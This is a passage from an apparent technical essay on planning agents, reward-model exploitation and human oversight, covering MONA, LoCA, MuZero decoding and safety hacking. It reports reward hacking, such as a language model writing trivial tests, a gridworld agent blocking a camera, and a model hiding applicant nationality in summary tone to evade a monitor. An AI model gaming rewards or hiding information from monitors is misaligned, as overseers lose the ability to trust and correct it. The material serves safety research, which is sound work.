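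Turner accepts that an agent with bad values can be deadly, but he considers this a different problem from an agent exploiting errors in an evaluator's judgement. A child who likes mocha when the parent likes latte isn't searching for drinks that the parent would wrongly approve of. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips may destroy what people care about because it needs the resources, without looking for errors in anyone's judgement. After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed much of their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

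Byrnes later distinguished two claims that the essays tend to conflate. The first is that an agent chooses plans by some internal score, which he considers true of people almost by definition, since they do what feels like a good idea. The second is that the agent thinks about the score and tries to raise it, as a hedonist does with pleasure. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Turner replied that he saw no disagreement and that he didn't object to agents of the first kind.

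### Planners and trained policies

A tree search over a reward model fits Turner's definition literally, because it optimizes the predicted score. If a plan gets a high score by mistake, the search has no separate measure of diamonds that could count against the plan. The same is true of CEM and MPPI.

But these planners are agents only in Byrnes's first sense. They rank plans by score without representing the evaluator or reasoning about how to trick it. Even without anything like evaluation-child's scheming, they can exploit the evaluator and do damage, as the drawer and Wall tasks showed.

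The planners lack value-child's ability to question his own way of thinking. According to Foster, an agent that maximizes over all plans considers what would happen if it carried out a plan, but never what would happen if it chose plans by this method. If it did, it could predict that the method would pick a plan that fools the grader, and use another method. Bakshi and Bose's calibrated search strength provides this check from outside the planner, by testing the reward model on the planner's own proposals.

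The premise about the number of plans applies less directly to Bakshi and Bose's planner. When Dai pressed him, Turner said his argument was mainly about search over the whole space of plans. Their planner compares only variations on a cloned policy's plan, so it never evaluates most of the plans that might fool the reward model. A planner with more samples or more varied proposals is closer to Turner's case.

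A policy trained in the background may not aim at high evaluations, even though the evaluator selects its behaviour during training. Training strengthens whatever computations led to high scores, and these need not include any representation of the evaluator.

The experiment in which a robot learned to open the wrong drawer gives no reason to think that the policy represents Robometer, the reward model used to train it, or looks for new ways to mislead that model. So Turner's warning about agents that hunt for errors doesn't apply, but Shah's objection does, because training selected behaviour that Robometer wrongly rated highly.

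The answer changes if training produces a policy that itself searches before it acts, and the next section gives some evidence for this. Such a policy must compare its options by some internal standard, which could be the intended goal, a substitute such as pictures of diamonds, or a prediction of the training evaluator's score. The policy would be evaluation-child only if it used the predicted score. If it used the substitute, it would be the kind of agent that worries Shah, and more search would make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

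A hybrid such as MuZero fits both descriptions. Its search directly optimizes predicted scores, while its policy network learns to imitate the search's choices without necessarily representing their purpose.

### Which premises can experiments test?

Researchers could test the effect of planning further ahead directly by keeping the reward model and the number of proposals fixed, lengthening the plans, and counting how often the top-scored plan is truly bad. The result might not favour Turner in every task, because longer plans can also reveal real consequences. On Hopper, for example, a 20-step plan was too short to include the robot's fall.

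Shah's two main objections can also be tested. Liu and colleagues' rankings and the wrong-drawer experiments give the objections some support, but neither result shows how often such failures happen with better evaluators.

To find out what a policy aims at, developers can separate things that always went together during training. Foster's example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin at the right-hand end of a level. An agent that aims for the coin and one that aims for the right-hand end behave alike until somebody moves the coin. To test whether an agent aims at high evaluations, a developer could train it under several graders, each with a written description, and then show it the description of a new grader with an obvious loophole. If the agent used the loophole at once, without having been rewarded for anything similar, it would probably be aiming at the score.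 If it ignored the loophole, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might not have noticed it.

Turner's claim that no grader will be secure is harder to test. Researchers can attack a particular grader and find errors, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it has none, and his percentages concern actors more capable than those in the robot experiments. The experiments described here also don't test his claim that reflective agents avoid fooling themselves, because their planners don't predict the effects of their own search. Researchers could build a planner that predicts these effects and can stop early, then see whether it stops before its plans get worse. That would test whether the planner avoids errors by its own standard, but Byrnes's objection would remain because that standard could still differ from the programmer's.

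## What can a person inspect before the agent acts?

If a planner judges plans by a different standard than its owner does, the owner could check each decision before the agent acts and stop the bad ones. Search looks well suited to this because it produces a plan, a prediction and a score before the agent moves, whereas a trained policy outputs only an action. How much this helps depends on whether a person can understand what the search produces and whether the agent does what the person approved.

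### What each arrangement exposes

Suppose somebody has just mopped the floor in B, and the robot is about to leave A. If the robot searches, it can display the plan "right, right", the predicted cells B and C, and the predicted return of 8. It can also display the route it rejected, which goes around the wall and has a predicted return of 6. An owner who has seen the wet floor can choose the longer route without knowing anything about the reward model.

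If the robot learned with Dyna-Q, it can display a value of 8 for "right" and 6 for "down", but its table doesn't record which routes or rewards those numbers stand for. A policy network gives only the probability of each move. Developers who keep the dynamics model can run the policy in it and show the owner a predicted route, but that prediction includes no alternatives and wasn't used to choose the move.

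| | Search when acting | Policy trained on simulated experience |
|---|---|---|
| For the decision at hand | Candidate plans, predicted states, scores, rejected options | An action or its probabilities, sometimes a value estimate |
| Before deployment | Dynamics model, evaluator, trial searches | Dynamics model, evaluator, simulated training data, the finished policy |
| After a person has checked it | The agent may replan at the next step | The policy stays the same until somebody retrains it |

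Background planning gives developers more time to inspect the agent before it acts. They can run a fixed policy from thousands of starting states, watch the failures and decide whether to release it. They can also look through the simulated data. In the corridor example, one simulated push of the button with a reward of 10 explains why the robot later heads the wrong way from many different cells, so finding that entry is more useful than reviewing any single trip. But testing doesn't give developers a stated plan to inspect for situations they didn't test.

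### How much there is to review

Tian and colleagues' CEM planner compares 9,000 candidate plans for one decision, 300 in each of 30 iterations. A person who spent ten seconds on each plan would need 25 hours to inspect them all. Each plan contains five predicted states, for a total of 45,000.

Bakshi and Bose's MPPI planner simulates 256 plans of 20 steps each, or 5,120 steps, before every action. An episode with the robot arm lasts 150 actions, so the planner simulates 38,400 plans and 768,000 steps, which is more than people can read. Training can also produce too much data to read, but people only have to review it once. Reviewing the 5,040 attempts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs would take 14 hours at ten seconds each.

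Showing the reviewer only a few of the best-scored candidates would reduce the work, but those candidates may offer little choice. This MPPI planner's proposals are all variations on one plan, and the two researchers couldn't tell most pairs apart. To offer a real alternative, such as the route around the wall, the search needs to deliberately keep some plans that differ from the best-scored one.

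Spot checks can miss a search's worst decisions. Bakshi and Bose compared hard search with a cautious rule that was given the true spread of the scorer's errors. Hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings. But at its worst state in each setting, it chose plans 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations worse than the average proposal, while the cautious rule never did worse than the average proposal at any of the 2,042 states. A reviewer who checks one decision in 20 would mostly see good choices and would have only a 5% chance of checking any particular bad one.

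### Approving only the chosen plan

Reviewing only the final plan reduces the reviewer's work to one plan per decision. With MPPI, that plan is a weighted average of the proposals, so it may not be one of the 256 plans the planner simulated. The software would have to simulate the average separately to show the reviewer where it leads.

The planner searches again after every action, so when a reviewer approves a plan of 20 actions, the robot is certain to carry out only the first. Reviewing every plan on the arm tasks would take 150 approvals per episode. Even if the reviewer judged every plan correctly, those plans might not match what the robot ends up doing, because the planner can keep switching plans, as it seems to have done in the drawer runs with human labels.

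The owner could make the robot finish whatever plan they approved, but then it couldn't react to surprises. Suppose the owner approves "right, right" and the door turns out to be locked. If the robot sticks to the plan, it pushes against the door and stops in B. If it replans with a corrected map, it takes a sensible route back through A and around the wall, but nobody has approved that route. Replanning tends to discard an approved plan when something unexpected happens, which is when the owner would most want to review the plan again.

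A compromise is to approve limits instead of plans. The owner could rule out crossing B, and software could reject any new plan predicted to enter it. The owner then makes one decision instead of hundreds, but this works only if the predicted states are accurate and somebody can tell from them where the robot will be.

### Why a high-scoring plan can also look good to a reviewer

A reviewer adds protection only to the extent that their mistakes differ from the evaluator's. Take the noisy evaluator described earlier, which scores a plan at Ĵ = J + e, its true return plus an independent error of the same spread. Let the reviewer's impression be J + u, where u has the same distribution as e, is also independent of J, and has a correlation of ρ with e. If all of these are jointly normal, then among plans with score Ĵ,

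average true return = Ĵ/2, and average impression = (1 + ρ) · Ĵ/2.

The highest-scoring of 256 plans scores 4.0 on average, but its true value averages 2.0. A reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the evaluator's will also rate it 2.0 on average. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer's average rating rises to 3.0, and with a correlation of 1 it reaches 4.0, the same as the evaluator's score. In all three cases, the reviewer would judge randomly chosen plans correctly on average. The bias appears only because the search picks a plan with a large evaluator error e, which tends to come with a large reviewer error u when the errors are correlated.

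Errors like these can arise when the evaluator learned from the reviewer's comparisons, or when both rely on the same camera angle. Checking how often the reviewer agrees with the evaluator doesn't expose the problem. In this example, a formula that Bakshi and Bose derive implies that once ρ exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the scores correlate more strongly with the reviewer's impressions than with the true returns, so agreement makes the evaluator look better than it is.

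The reviewer's evidence can mislead as well, since the predicted outcomes of failing plans can look right, as they did on the Wall task.

### Decoding MuZero's predictions

Some predictions aren't readable without extra work. For example, MuZero's internal states need not resemble the game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder, a network that turns an internal state back into a picture of the board or screen. They trained it together with MuZero on two board games (Go on a 9 × 9 board and Gomoku, where five stones in a row win) and three Atari games (Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong).

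The decoder had no consistent effect on how well the agents played. Its pictures were better for the board games than for the Atari games, where small moving objects blurred or disappeared. In the board games, the decoded stones matched the real ones a few steps ahead but were blurry 20 steps ahead. With about 400 passes per move, the board-game search reaches an average depth of 15 steps, so a reviewer would often have to judge states at depths where the pictures get worse.

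In Breakout, the decoder couldn't show the ball even in the current state, before the model had predicted anything. The agent still scored about 359 points, so its internal states probably contained information about the ball that the decoder failed to recover. The decoder is a separate learned network and the search never uses its pictures, so they can omit something that matters to the agent's decision.

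Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree from a Gomoku game. MuZero doesn't apply the rules inside its tree, so some branches contained impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after a player had won. The decoded boards were clear for states that could occur in a real game and blurry for impossible ones.

A blurry board therefore seems a useful sign that the model has reached unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't show that the evaluation is wrong. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value estimate still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. A reviewer who rejected every branch with a blurry board would reject many sound evaluations. Such branches are also common near the end of a game and make up a larger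 share of larger trees.

Even a perfectly clear search tree might not contain a line of play that explains the move. MuZero compares averages over many states, and Guei and colleagues found that in Go, averages over 15 or 30 predicted steps were much more accurate than single values, which they attribute to overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. So a reviewer could find an obvious mistake in one state even though the decision is right. More search strengthened the agents in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, searches of thousands of passes per move weakened them while also giving a reviewer more to read.

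### Plans inside a trained policy

A policy that acts without an explicit search may still plan internally, and in one case researchers have found a way to read such plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A box pushed into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from 250 million steps of play, without a dynamics model or a search algorithm. Its network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

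The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. Each probe received only a layer's 32 numbers for that square and had five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never. The probes did far better than similar ones given the puzzle itself, so the network, rather than the probes, had apparently computed the agent's future moves.

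The answers, drawn as arrows on the grid, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed before the agent moved. In one puzzle, the agent first planned to push a box through a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. It then replaced this plan with a longer route. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

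Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by changing them. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with two such routes for a box. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with patterns from untrained probes.

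| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' results varied widely between repetitions, but the trained probes did better in every layer. Changes of this kind also let the agent solve some puzzles that it otherwise solved only with extra time to think.

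This suggests that a person could review a trained policy by making the agent wait, reading its plan off the grid, and correcting the plan before the agent moves. But the agent keeps revising its plan as it acts, so an approval would go out of date, just as it does with a replanning search. The decoded plans also often contained errors, such as a missing arrow, especially in the parts where the agent walks without pushing a box.

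Sokoban is an unusually easy case because the researchers guessed correctly which facts the agent would represent, and the agent's network stores information about each square in a matching position. They found similar evidence in another type of network and preliminary evidence in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan like this. A bigger gap for evaluator exploitation is that the probes show which route the agent plans to take but not the standard by which it prefers that route. If the agent had learned to value the wrong thing, a reviewer would have to infer this from the route.

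### Approving steps during training

People can also give their judgement earlier, while the policy is still learning. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method for this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow it. In the new method, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define it, training chooses the action a in state s that maximizes only

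r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the corridor, MONA would stop the false 10 points for the button from spreading back from cell to cell. When the robot is four steps from the button, its choice depends on which direction the overseer approves of, and an overseer who wants it to dock will approve of steps towards the dock. But if the robot starts in the button's cell, it still gets the 10 points immediately for pushing the button.

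The method targets reward hacking that needs several steps, each useless without the others. Farquhar and colleagues compared it in three settings with ordinary training that used exactly the same rewards.

In the first setting, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and earned reward if it passed those tests. Another language model acted as the overseer and scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better.

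In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then had to accept or reject it based on the summary. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it in 70% of cases. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, so an English applicant got a more sceptical summary than a Welsh applicant with identical finances. A person reading one summary would have seen nothing wrong. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

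The third setting is closest to background planning, because the researchers computed the policy from a table of a small grid world. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box dropping. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized a single step pushed in one box, as intended. As the approval got noisier, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, although some horizons still produced good results without the agent blocking the camera.

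Withholding the outcome from the overseer was essential. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed the task after each summary, and its result was used as the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it.

### How much MONA depends on the overseer

MONA still trains the agent to win approval, so the agent can gain from misleading the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove only that the agent has no incentive to influence later states and rewards. They propose making steps small enough for the overseer to judge, because they argue that tricks within one step are easier to spot. In the programming task, the agent could trick the overseer by writing a program that lists the expected answers, so they penalized long programs to discourage this.

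On the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, who co-developed MONA, why it didn't lead to trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought the main reason was that the model scoring the tests gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. The result therefore seems to depend on an overseer that rates the better step at least slightly higher.

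Filan also described an overseer who foresees that a step will lead to high reward but doesn't foresee the trick behind it. This overseer would approve the first step of a reward hack, whereas one who didn't foresee the reward would have no reason to approve it, and one who also foresaw the trick would refuse. Lindner agreed that this could happen if, for example, a prediction market supplied the approval, because some traders might notice the trick and bet on the high reward. He thought it unlikely when a person thinks a plan through, because he couldn't come up with a convincing case in which someone predicts the result that well but misses how it comes about.

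The method keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought a top player might well have approved the move, because Lee and the commentators took it seriously as soon as they saw it. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. The MONA experiments don't show how much performance the method would lose when the reward is accurate, because it lowered only the measured reward, which was flawed by design.

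In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because better monitoring could still deal with those systems' reward hacking. They intend it for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow. Unlike someone reviewing a search, a MONA overseer doesn't have to keep up with the agent, and could spend days judging one step or commission a research project to do so. But training needs a very large number of these judgements, and in the two language-model experiments other models supplied them. Such an approval model is also a learned evaluator, and the policy optimizes against its errors one step at a time.

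## How quickly does behaviour change once a flaw is corrected?

Once the robot's owner notices the tracks across the wet floor in B, they can lower the reward for crossing B, forbid the robot from crossing it, or reject the next plan that crosses it. How soon the robot changes its behaviour depends on how many of its parts still contain results computed under the old reward.

### Three corrections in three kinds of agent

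A pure search adds up predicted rewards without a value function, so it stores nothing that depends on the reward. If the owner edits the reward model to subtract five points for crossing B, the next search scores the route through the door at 3 and the route around the wall at 6, so the robot goes around. A search with a learned terminal value also uses the new rewards immediately, but the value it adds at the end of each plan is still based on the old ones. A background-trained policy doesn't use the reward model when it acts, so it behaves as before until developers retrain it.

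The table shows what developers have to recompute in each case.

| Correction | Pure search | Search with a learned terminal value | Background-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the reward | The next search | The next search and the value function | Rewards in the training data, then the value function and policy |
| Add a constraint | The next search | The next search, and the value function if it counts on forbidden steps | The policy, unless a separate filter blocks its actions |
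| Veto a plan | The next search | The next search | Nothing to veto except single actions |

An agent can get stuck when a new constraint is added but its value function is out of date. Suppose the owner closes a room that used to be a shortcut, 20 steps from the robot. A five-step search doesn't reach the room from there, and the value function still reflects the open shortcut, so the robot drives to the room's entrance. There the search rejects every plan that goes in. The best remaining plans end beside the entrance, where the old values are highest, so the robot may wait there indefinitely instead of taking a detour. A filter on a trained policy can have the same effect if the policy keeps selecting the move into the room and the filter keeps blocking it.

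A veto is the shortest-lived correction, because replanning may produce almost the same plan. To make it last, somebody has to decide what was wrong with the plan and turn that into a constraint or a training example. In a hybrid like MuZero, the policy prior can also delay a correction by steering the search towards the actions it favoured before.

### New rewards, old values

It is easy to assume that any agent that searches will respond to a corrected reward model straight away. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, and searches five steps ahead. The whole future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, of which the five predicted steps contribute

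(1 − 0.99⁵) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 4.9.

The other 95.1 points, about 95% of the score, come from the value function. With TD-MPC2's three-step plans, the share would be 97%.

Suppose a robot can work in the left room, where the old reward model gives 1 point per step, or the right room, where it gives 0.8. A developer finds that the left room's work is useless and corrects the reward there to 0, but doesn't change the value function.

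| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Five predicted steps, corrected reward | 0 | 3.9 |
| Old value function, discounted | 95.1 | 76.1 |
| Score of the plan | 95.1 | 80.0 |
| Correct score | 0 | 80.0 |

The robot still chooses the left room. Even a penalty of 3 points per step wouldn't change that, because the score would only drop to 80.4. Searching 23 steps ahead would be enough to change the choice, but the dynamics model's errors grow over longer predictions.

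The alternative is to retrain the value function. If its targets consist of five corrected rewards plus the discounted old estimate, each complete round of updates multiplies the left room's value by 0.951. The search switches rooms after four rounds, and the value falls below a tenth of its old level after 46. With one-step targets, the switch takes 18 rounds and the fall takes 230. A round moves the value of every state in the room to its target, which may take many gradient steps with a neural network. Developers also have to recompute the rewards in any stored data, or the value function will keep learning from the old ones.

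Resetting the value function to zero would fix this choice immediately, because the scores would be 0 and 3.9. But the robot would then ignore anything more than five steps away.

### Testing whether a local change spreads

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, devised a test of how well agents adapt to a change they have seen in only one place. The name stands for Local Change Adaptation, and the idea comes from neuroscience experiments that check whether people and animals plan with a model.

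The agent first learns an environment with two exits. Reaching T1 gives 4 points and reaching T2 gives 2, so from almost everywhere it should go to T1. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains for a while in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it can learn about the new reward but gets no new experience anywhere else. Finally it trains in the whole environment again, while the researchers regularly start it about halfway between the exits and check whether it goes to T2. The LoCA regret is the number of these final training steps, each weighted by the share of test runs that fail to reach T2. The regret is 0 if the agent already goes to T2 in every test when this final phase begins and keeps doing so.

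In a small grid, the results depended heavily on how the agent planned.

| Method | LoCA regret, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learned model, recalculates all values | 0 |
| Learned model, updates only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| Sarsa(λ), no model | 14,920 |
| Q-learning, no model | 39,520 |

How quickly behaviour changes also depends on what the model predicts. A model that predicted the state five steps ahead had a regret of 34,770, compared with 1,680 for a one-step model, although the five-step model had learned the task faster from scratch. Its predictions assumed that the agent would keep behaving as it had before the change.

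On a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, MuZero's best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). Running 100 search passes per move instead of 50 made little difference. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, suggest that stored value targets are part of the cause, because targets for states outside the zone stay the same while the agent trains inside it. Reanalyse would refresh these targets but keep the old recorded rewards.

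Wan and colleagues also simplified the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if it learns to act almost optimally from everywhere while training only around T1. They compared three planners that had done about equally well before the change. The one that updated the values of randomly chosen states passed, while the one that updated only the current state and the one with a two-step model failed. Their results show that a half-finished correction can leave an agent worse off than no correction. The two planners that failed mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the 1 point.

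### Why PlaNet and Dreamer failed

Wan and colleagues then tested two agents that learn from camera images. PlaNet searches with CEM and has no value function, while DreamerV2 trains a policy in imagination. Both had to move a simulated arm to one of two targets. PlaNet still failed after 250,000 further steps, and DreamerV2 still failed after 500,000. PlaNet failed despite searching at decision time because its reward model was wrong.

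The cause was the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which these agents train their models. A large buffer still held many examples of the old reward at T1. Emptying the buffer when the reward changed let the reward model learn the new value at T1, but the model forgot the rewards elsewhere.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) shows the same dilemma in DreamerV2's predictions. With a large replay buffer, DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 points at T1 instead of 1. With a small one, it predicted T1 correctly but no longer predicted any reward at T2.

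One solution is to delete old data only where new data comes in. A network trained on early random movements estimates which states are close together, and once a neighbourhood is full, each new observation replaces the oldest one there. With this method, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna-Q all passed. In one small grid, Dyna-Q needed only about 25,600 stored steps, while the best ordinary buffer held 1.8 million and still failed in the end. However, these tasks were easy to explore, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target.

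Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the same three agents adapt much faster. Their agents divide the environment into regions with similar rewards and use a separate output to predict reward in each. When a reward looks anomalous, the agent clears the old data for that region and retrains only that region's output. The agents consistently found three regions, one for each target and one for everything else. This test is unusually easy to divide this way, and a reward with many overlapping causes would be harder.

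Later work has mostly studied changes in dynamics. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) extends DreamerV3 to discard old data when it detects a jump in prediction error. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a physical model car needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in its dynamics, and about 40,000 to adapt from simulation to reality. The study leaves changes in reward to future work. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the reward by giving a simulated hopping robot a new target speed between episodes. Ordinary Dreamer struggled, while versions that also received an estimate of the current task adapted.

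*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from the LoCA results that neither a learned model nor search is enough for an agent to revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. It also notes that LoCA tests only a narrow, local change in reward.

In the LoCA experiments, the environment changed and the agent had to learn the new reward from experience. A developer who can directly replace the reward model skips that step. PlaNet could then use the correct rewards in its next search, whereas DreamerV2 would still have to retrain its policy. But if the correction comes as 50 new human comparisons added to 2,000 old ones, the developer faces the same dilemma, since the old labels may outweigh the new ones and training on the new ones alone may erase what the reward model learned from the old ones.

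### Guardrails enforced by search

Yann LeCun wants to make AI systems safe through optimization at run time. In an architecture he proposed in 2022, the agent uses a world model to search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of that cost is built in, and training can't change it. A trainable critic estimates what the built-in cost will be after the plan ends.

LeCun calls this objective-driven AI. Guardrails are additional cost terms or constraints that apply to every plan. He contrasts this with language models. Developers train those to behave well on a sample of prompts but can't be sure what they will do on others. An objective-driven system could act only by pursuing its objectives within its guardrails. In August 2025, he wrote that such a system would need many simple guardrails, such as not running people over, as well as broad ones such as submission to humans and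 empathy.

Like pure search, this design applies a new guardrail to the next plan. But the critic learned its estimates before the guardrail existed, so until developers retrain it, it can still lead the agent to the entrance of the closed room.

Steven Byrnes sees some value in the design's separate parts, because developers know where each one is, what it is for and how it learns, even if the world model and the critic each consist of a trillion unreadable numbers. This allows interventions that a language model doesn't. But he objects that the design leaves the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to write a built-in cost that would make a powerful agent kind or obedient. Even if the planner, the critic and the world model all worked as intended, the system could still make and carry out a plan to kill people. He considers this the central danger, rather than stranger possibilities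 such as a second planner hidden inside the world model.

Simple guardrails avoid part of this objection, because people can define what it means not to run someone over. But the agent still has to predict where its plan leads and recognize a person there. If it uses learned models for this, the guardrail has errors too.

### Search can exploit the constraint too

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what it calls safety hacking, in which a system returns an output that passes a learned safety model but is unsafe. The system samples N outputs, discards those that the safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest learned reward among the rest.

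Suppose 1% of sampled plans are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model scores them above every safe plan. The system then returns an unsafe plan whenever it samples at least one of them, which happens 63% of the time with 100 plans and over 99% of the time with 500.

Safety hacking becomes likely if the highest scores come mostly from unsafe plans, even if some safe plans outscore some unsafe ones. More precisely, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 if there is a rising threshold above which the expected number of accepted safe plans falls to zero while the expected number of accepted unsafe plans grows without limit.

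Average accuracy gives little protection against a search that finds rare errors. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which a share ε of the outputs is unsafe but accepted, and the root-mean-square errors of both models shrink in proportion to √ε. When ε is one in 10,000, the safety model's error is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a search over 30,000 samples still returns an unsafe output 95% of the time.

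A gentler search limits the damage. Let κ be the unsafe share of the accepted plans before any ranking by reward, and let χ² measure how far the selection moves from those plans. Then

|unsafe share after selection − κ| ≤ √(χ² · κ(1 − κ)).

If κ is 1% and χ² is 1, at most 11% of the selected plans are unsafe, no matter how many plans the planner samples. Wachi and colleagues propose a selection rule that bounds χ² with the same kind of linear weights that Bakshi and Bose derived for errors in the reward.

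This doesn't remove the unsafe plans that the filter lets through. A random accepted plan would still be unsafe with probability κ, and for some reward models the gentler rule isn't safer than picking the top-scoring plan. Developers have to improve the safety model to reduce κ.

Wachi and colleagues found that the same mechanism drove the increase in safety hacking in their experiments with language models. As the number of samples grew, an accepted unsafe response became more likely to outrank every safe one. The theorems assume independent samples from a fixed policy, so they don't directly cover tree search or planners that refine their proposals step by step. Still, they show why an owner can't assume that a learned constraint needs no further checking once it's added. The constraint takes effect at once, but a harder search is more likely to find the plans it wrongly allows.

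### Correcting the reward before deployment

Some methods try to deal with flaws in the reward before the agent acts on them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward that a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the environments they had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in those environments:

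P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true return in training).

Here β is how good the designer is at writing rewards, and the average is over the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out which rewards could plausibly be the true one.

Suppose the robot's owner wrote its reward with only dry floors in mind. The true reward may or may not include a five-point penalty for wet floors. Both versions would have led to the same behaviour in training, so both remain plausible given the written reward. When B turns out to be wet, the route through the door is worth 8 without the penalty and 3 with it, while the way round is worth 6 in both cases. A cautious planner that ranks routes by their lowest plausible return goes around, even though nobody has corrected the reward.

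Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer's training map has grass, dirt and a target, but the test map also has lava. If an agent takes the written reward literally, it drives through the lava, while the cautious agent avoids it. In another version, some cells look like grass to one sensor and like the target to another, and the cautious agent heads for a target on which both sensors agree. In the hardest versions, the designer hasn't built a lava detector, so the agent has to notice from raw sensor readings that the terrain is new.

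Exact inference requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. This is impractical for large sets of rewards, so the agents use approximations. The method also relies on knowing what the designer considered. If the training rooms had contained wet floors and the owner had forgotten the penalty, the robot would conclude that tracks probably don't matter. A planner this cautious may also avoid harmless things just because they are new.

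Another approach is to ask people about behaviour that hasn't happened yet. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, first train a dynamics model on recorded data, then use it to invent trajectories for a person to label as good, unsafe or neutral. Their method, ReQueST, looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- those on which several reward models disagree
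- those with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal what a planner would exploit
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe behaviour
- those least like the trajectories the person has already labelled.

For each kind, it chooses the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the trajectory fits the description and p is its probability under the learned model. A high λ keeps the trajectories realistic, and a low one allows stranger but possibly more informative cases.

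In a navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and started in the opposite corner at test time, close to a trap. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods collected feedback only on trajectories the agent had carried out in training. They never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

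The best λ depended on the task. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when the trajectories strictly followed the dynamics model. In the navigation task, that restriction would have kept it from asking about the trap.

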